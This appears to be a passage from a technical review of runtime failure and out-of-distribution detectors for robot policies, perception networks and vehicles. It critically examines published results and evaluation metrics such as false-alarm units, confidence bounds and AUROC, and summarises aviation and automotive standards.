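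To isolate the threshold's effect, they also replaced STAC's constant threshold with a time-varying band. Each result below lists weighted accuracy, then mean detection time in steps.

| Task | Average completion time | Constant threshold | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 151 | 0.38 / 352 | 0.76 / 119 |
| Nut on peg, camera moved | 195 | 0.63 / 373 | 0.64 / 118 |
| Passing a hammer | 469 | 0.43 / 655 | 0.45 / 313 |
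| Passing a hammer, camera moved | 484 | 0.72 / 638 | 0.46 / 241 |
| Assembling a tool rack | 480 | 0.26 / 662 | 0.37 / 295 |
| Assembling a tool rack, camera moved | 505 | 0.47 / 675 | 0.50 / 304 |
| Moving a can | 116 | 0.31 / 384 | 0.22 / 306 |
| Moving a can, camera moved | 116 | 0.26 / 386 | 0.05 / 208 |

The band made detection faster in every setting. With the constant threshold, the alarm came on average long after a successful run would have ended, too late to be useful. This delay is plausible for a growing sum, because a constant threshold has to exceed the final total of nearly every successful run.

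The accuracy figures are less convincing. The band improved them in five settings and worsened them in three. Weighted accuracy also multiplies the share of failures caught by the share of runs that succeed. In the nut task, 90 per cent of runs succeed, so catching failures has 90 per cent of the weight. A detector that flagged every run at the first step would score 0.90 there, better than the band's 0.76. The 0.05 in the last row means the monitor caught at most about 6 per cent of failures.

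A real two-armed robot was tested on folding a red towel and wiping up a spill, with 20 or 50 runs per condition. The researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With bands calibrated in the ordinary setting, most scores performed worse in these altered settings, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues explain that successful runs in the altered settings were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable if jerky movements are dangerous, but a run that folds the towel slowly still completes the task.

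Their remedy was to recalibrate with successful runs from the altered setting. This helps after a planned change, such as buying green towels, but nobody can collect such runs before an unforeseen change. The researchers also set the band's width with only 12 to 23 runs. With 12, even a width set by the highest value limits false alarms only to 1 in 13, about 8 per cent, instead of the intended 5.

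### Learning from failures in many tasks

Novelty is an even weaker warning sign for a vision-language-action model, a policy that follows written instructions and has to handle tasks it has never seen. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs. A small network g reads the policy's internal features e at each step, and a sigmoid function σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. The score is the running sum

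s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training pushes the score towards t in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. The alarm threshold is a band like the one Xu and colleagues use, again calibrated on successful runs.

The developers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. The simulated tests used 500 runs for each policy in LIBERO, a set of household tasks, and 800 runs in SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces real robot set-ups. The real test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The table shows the AUROC multiplied by 100, and the last column gives the best alternative method in each row.

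| Policy and test | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks | Best alternative, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.68 | 73.47 | 69.45 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 90.06 | 80.44 | 85.31 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 73.50 | 73.27 | 75.19 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 89.50 | 84.82 | 74.66 |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 86.76 | 64.16 | 60.27 |

On the real arm, the *SAFE* detector worked well for familiar tasks but was only moderately better than guessing for new ones. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, the detector did better on new tasks, although two other methods each beat it in one of the four tests. Those methods sample ten plans per step, which slows the policy, while the *SAFE* detector adds less than a millisecond.

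In the LIBERO tests, the simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest and elapsed time alone could separate them perfectly from successful ones. To correct for this when computing the AUROC, the developers cut every run of a task to the length of that task's shortest run.

The band raised more false alarms than its target in three of the five tests because the developers calibrated it on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones. They also chose the detector's settings by its performance on the calibration runs, which could make the band slightly too narrow.

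The alarms often came before a human annotator judged that someone should intervene. For π₀-FAST in LIBERO, 40 per cent of the failures triggered an alarm right after the first time step, at a setting that allowed false alarms in 15 per cent of successful runs. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position rather than a developing mistake. Such an alarm is still useful if a person can take over, but it does not indicate when the robot will fail. The developers did not interrupt any of the runs.

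### Warnings during a run

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (June 2026) let warnings change what the robot was doing, though only in simulation. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

Mahato and Ren's monitor applies logistic regression to the activity of one layer of the policy. They trained it to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure and tested it on the last 15. Within failed runs, it separated those 15 steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. But the training and test runs began from the same starting positions, and they caution that the result does not show how well the monitor would predict failures in new episodes. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC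 fell to 0.689. Part of the signal may also reflect how far the task has progressed, since many failures come late in a run.

The monitor used a constant warning threshold, the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, and began a warning after two consecutive scores above it. It still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, measured on the same runs used to set the threshold. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because without the monitor the policy failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs. A band could reduce warnings that always occur in the same phase, but Mahato and Ren did not test one.

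They tried responding to a warning by pausing, repeating the last action or ending the run. With the black rectangle, the monitor gave about ten warnings per run when the robot paused and about eight when it repeated its last action. The average lead time was more than 180 steps, far longer than the 20 steps the monitor had learned to recognise. Many of the early warnings were therefore probably not signs of the coming failure.

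When warnings were set to end the run, the monitor stopped about 91 of 100 runs. Without the monitor, 17 runs from the same starting positions had succeeded. If the stopped runs would have had the same outcomes, at least eight of them would have completed the task. The published results give no success rates for pausing or repeating an action, so it is unclear whether either response ever prevented a failure.

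## How the detectors are evaluated, and what the scores leave out

Most of the studies described so far measure how often a detector is right, and few measure whether its alarms made the system safer. Their figures are also hard to compare because researchers count different units, disagree on what makes an alarm correct, and test on anything from separate photographs to a running control loop.

### The unit behind a percentage

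A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent can be unusable or excellent. The figures in the table are for a machine that runs continuously and takes 20 images a second.

| Unit | Units per hour | False alarms at a rate of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 72,000 | 720 an hour |
| Separate window of 20 images | 3,600 | 36 an hour |
| Seven-second episode | 514 | about 5 an hour |
| Hour | 1 | one every 100 hours |

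If the windows slide forward one image at a time, there are as many windows as images, so a 1 per cent alarm rate again means 720 alarms an hour.

The detection rate also depends on whether researchers count images or episodes. If they count episodes, a single alarm at any time during a fault counts as a detection. A detector that raised alarms at random in 1 per cent of images would therefore be credited with detecting 76 per cent of faults that last 140 images, but it would also raise false alarms in 76 per cent of ordinary episodes of that length. A paper that gave detections per episode and false alarms per image could report a detection rate of 76 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

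Pooling images from many episodes also gives long episodes more weight. One episode of 1,000 images counts as much as ten episodes of 100, so a good pooled score may mostly reflect a few long episodes. The mean time to false alarm, which Guo and Su used for traffic forecasts, avoids some of these problems if researchers state its unit, because it is a duration.

### What zero false alarms can prove

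At several settings, Cai and Koutsoukos's braking detectors raised no false alarm in 108 ordinary episodes. If the true rate is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁸. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For n episodes,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For n = 108 it gives 2.7 per cent, so the true rate could be as high as one false alarm in every 37 episodes. The same formula applies to other perfect results, including detections without a miss.

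| Result | Cases | Upper limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, no false alarm in the heavy-rain test | 26 | 10.9% |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, no false alarm on recorded Ford drives | 50 | 5.8% |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, no false alarm in simulated braking | 108 | 2.7% |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, no missed rain in simulated braking | 92 | 3.2% |
| Agia and colleagues, no missed failure of the chair-pushing robot | 10 | 25.9% |

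To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur in at most one episode in 10,000, researchers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 episodes without a false alarm. At seven seconds each, that is 58 hours of braking, which is easy in a simulator but very laborious on a test track. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 episodes. A target of one false alarm in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours of testing, or nearly three and a half years of continuous operation.

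Counting images instead of episodes does not solve this. The 108 episodes contain about 15,000 images, for which the formula would give a limit of 0.02 per cent per image if they were independent, but neighbouring images are far too similar for that. The limit also applies only to episodes like those in the test, so thirty thousand braking runs on one simulated road provide little evidence about a different road.

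Tuning on the test episodes can weaken the limit further if the designer picks the best of several detectors or settings. If a designer tries 12 settings and reports one without false alarms, a cautious correction divides the 5 per cent by 12, which raises the limit from 2.7 to 4.9 per cent. Testing the chosen setting on fresh episodes makes the correction unnecessary. Raising a single threshold until the last false alarm disappears does not weaken the limit. The resulting detector's true rate of false alarms can exceed p only if all 108 episodes scored below a level that a share p of ordinary episodes exceed, and the chance of that is again (1 − p)¹⁰⁸.

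### Unfamiliar input, wrong output or failed run

An alarm can count as correct if the input came from another distribution, if the learned component made an error, or if the whole system failed. In the test with painted lines on the road, every alarm was correct by the first standard, but about a third were not followed by a crash.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect the network's errors. They call the inputs that a network handles correctly its scope, and they call finding the other inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the right one, an ideal OMS monitor accepts x exactly when f(x) = Ω(x). An ideal OOD detector accepts every input from the training distribution, even those the network gets wrong.

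They also object that the edge of the training distribution is a matter of choice. When they brightened a set of test photographs, accuracy dropped by about 13 per cent, but the network still classified more than 80 per cent correctly. The data do not determine whether those photographs are out of distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can count the network's errors.

The experiments used three collections of small images and two network designs. They paired each collection with nine shifted sets: three with new kinds of object; three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation; and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Using both network designs with every pairing gave 54 scenarios.

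Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting every shifted image and accepting every ordinary one. When the shifted images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share when the images were altered or attacked, and in those cases it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

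The figure of 93 per cent depends on how many shifted images the test contains. Suppose the network gets 7.5 per cent of ordinary images wrong and fails on every image of a new kind of object. With equal numbers of both, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/1.075, or 93 per cent, of the errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new object, ordinary images cause most of the errors, and the same detector catches 12 per cent. OOD detection would therefore catch a smaller share of errors in normal operation, where new objects are rarer than in the experiment.

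The researchers then compared six real monitors in pairs across all 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the internal features that the network computes for its training images and flags any image whose features fall outside, clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but not of the shifted images. A designer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore pick the wrong one. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score. A designer could find that threshold only with labelled examples of the shift, so their scores are best cases.

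One network in the experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to the full training set treats those 127 as normal. Leaving misclassified images out of the fitting raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) gives a stronger example of the same argument. The paper monitors a network that finds people in photographs, and labels an image unsafe if the network missed at least one person. The monitor compares the network's internal features with a representation of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training makes the two similar on safe images and different on unsafe ones.

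Without a monitor, the network found 64.3 per cent of the people. Three OOD methods, with thresholds set on separate data to flag 5 per cent of safe images, raised this to only 65.1–65.5 per cent in the images they accepted. The new monitor raised it to 84.5 per cent. Much of this advantage may come from training on labelled failures, which the OOD methods did not use. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels but using only the DINO description reached 69.1 per cent.

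The results were much closer on drawings, tattoos, craft objects and pictures of bad weather. The new monitor averaged 34.2 per cent, compared with 32.8 for the best OOD method and 29.1 without a monitor. The paper's conclusion claims 85 per cent for these images too, which its results do not support. On sketches, the best OOD method beat the new monitor by 34.1 to 29.5 per cent. Novelty may therefore be a useful warning of errors when the shift is extreme, but nearly useless on ordinary images.

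Counting the component's errors is still only a substitute for counting the system's failures. The taxiing aircraft recovered from some large position errors and left the runway after some small ones. Hodge and colleagues observe that some authors treat "out of distribution" and "unsafe" as synonyms and then read a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

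Guérin, Delmas and their colleague Guiochet later helped test several kinds of monitor on one aviation task. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors:

- A domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the limits for which the designers intended the system. It uses data from satellite navigation and motion sensors.
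- An OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- An OMS monitor draws boxes around the network's internal features for correct detections, like Outside-the-Box, and rejects detections that fall outside them.

The training images showed 22 runways, and the 2,212 test images showed 79 others. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split of the images would have let the network train on near-copies of the test images. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or outlined the runway too inaccurately.

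The researchers report three shares of all images. The safety gain is the share with a wrong answer that the monitor rejects, the residual hazard is the share with a wrong answer that it accepts, and the availability cost is the share with a correct answer that it rejects. The last column of the table is derived from these shares.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
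|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2 per cent. The error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not lower it. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance by itself, since 38 per cent of the images it rejected contained errors.

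Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. That is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images at random would show almost the same pattern.

In another test, the researchers added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the images, at three strengths each. The OOD monitor now caught nearly all the errors in many conditions, but in five of the 15 it did so by rejecting every image. In medium fog, the error rate rose only from 20 to 26 per cent, yet the monitor rejected 79 per cent of the network's correct answers. The researchers consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. But fog can last for a whole approach, and pilots would then lose most of the camera's guidance at a time when they might need it more than usual.

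The OMS monitor failed differently. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected 6 per cent of the wrong answers and 46 per cent of the correct ones. A likely reason is that the monitor examines only the objects the network has marked, so it has nothing to reject if noise hides the runway completely and the network marks nothing.

Dario and colleagues acknowledge that these losses of availability are too large for safety-critical use. They judged each image separately, so the results don't show how many landings the monitors would have interrupted.

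### Recorded data or a closed loop

With recorded data, researchers can check whether an alarm came before a failure but not whether it would have prevented one. A closed-loop test can show whether alarms prevent failures, but once the fallback controller takes over, nobody knows whether that run would have failed without it.

In a simulator, researchers can run every episode twice from the same random seed, once with the fallback enabled and once with it disabled. This resembles matched-time scoring, except that the two runs differ in the response instead of the fault. The table shows a made-up result for 1,000 episodes.

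| | Succeeds with the monitor | Fails with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 978 | 2 |
| Fails without it | 16 | 4 |

The monitor reduces the failures from 20 to six. Two of the six are new failures caused by the fallback, for instance when sudden braking leads to a collision from behind. Suppose alarms came in 18 of the 20 runs that fail without the monitor and in 49 of the other 980. A study of recordings would then report a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Neither rate shows that two of the alarms came too late to prevent a failure, or that the fallback caused two failures.

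Gupta and colleagues made this kind of comparison by measuring how much the fallback shrank the taxiing aircraft's set of unsafe states. Researchers cannot repeat a run exactly on a physical machine, so they have to compare two groups of runs. They would need about 1,000 runs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant drop in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

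### Costs that AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses one. Suppose detector A gives 90 per cent of faulty episodes higher scores than any ordinary episode, and the scores of the other 10 per cent are distributed like those of ordinary episodes. Detector B gives 90 per cent of ordinary episodes lower scores than any faulty episode, and the scores of the other 10 per cent are distributed like those of faulty episodes. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.95.

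When set to catch 90 per cent of faults, detector A raises no false alarms, while detector B raises them in 9 per cent of ordinary episodes. When set to catch 99 per cent, A raises false alarms in 90 per cent of ordinary episodes and B in about 10 per cent. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed fault and a needless stop would each be, which the AUROC does not take into account.

The score also depends on which shifts the researchers chose to test. Hodge and colleagues note that out-of-distribution inputs close to the training data are much harder to detect than very different ones, and that many fields outside image analysis have no standard test sets. A high AUROC on heavy snow may therefore be a poor guide to how well the detector recognises light drizzle.

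False alarms cause a further problem when a person has to respond to them. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many make operators distrust the system, and Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge, though their experiments involved no operators. The effect on safety could be large. If a detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous cases but the operator acts on only 60 per cent of its alarms, the two together handle about 59 per cent of dangerous cases. A detector that catches 90 per cent and always gets a response would be much safer, despite its lower score.

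AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm comes. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 metres to stop. An alarm raised 30 metres from the obstacle counts as a successful detection, but the car still hits the obstacle at 43 km/h.

A mean detection delay can hide slow alarms. If 19 alarms come after half a second and one after ten seconds, the mean is just under one second. When researchers average only over detected faults, a detector can improve its mean by missing faults it would otherwise have caught late. A more useful figure is the share of failures in which the alarm leaves enough time for the fallback to work. This calculation should include computing time, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

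### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to ask for monitoring during operation. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, aviation certification guidance requires operators to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check whether those conditions match the training distribution.

These demands require different tools. Torens and Gupta give the example of a system approved only for use between 10 am and 2 pm. A clock can enforce that limit without any statistics, but checking images against the training distribution requires a detector, a threshold and evidence for both.

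The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, its proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications and guidance on complying with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations reported in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* that EASA had opened the proposal for three months of comments and planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

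The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish an industry standard for aircraft systems with machine learning in June 2026, according to its August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development.

Developers also have to turn general goals into requirements for a particular network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving only limited guidance on this step.

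For cars, the main document is the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, but does not detail specific methods. The August 2024 draft has a clause on metrics, measurements and threshold design. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, manufacturers cannot use a single metric or final test report as proof of safety under the specification, and must combine evidence from requirements, data and tests with runtime safeguards and monitoring in operation. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object-detection network.

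A measurable requirement for the emergency braking system could be that the monitor raises at most one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary runs, and raises an alarm while the car can still stop in at least 99 per cent of the runs that would otherwise end in a collision. Verifying the first part at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 ordinary runs without a false alarm. Verifying the second at the same confidence takes 299 runs that would end in a collision with the monitor off, and the alarm must come in time in all of them.
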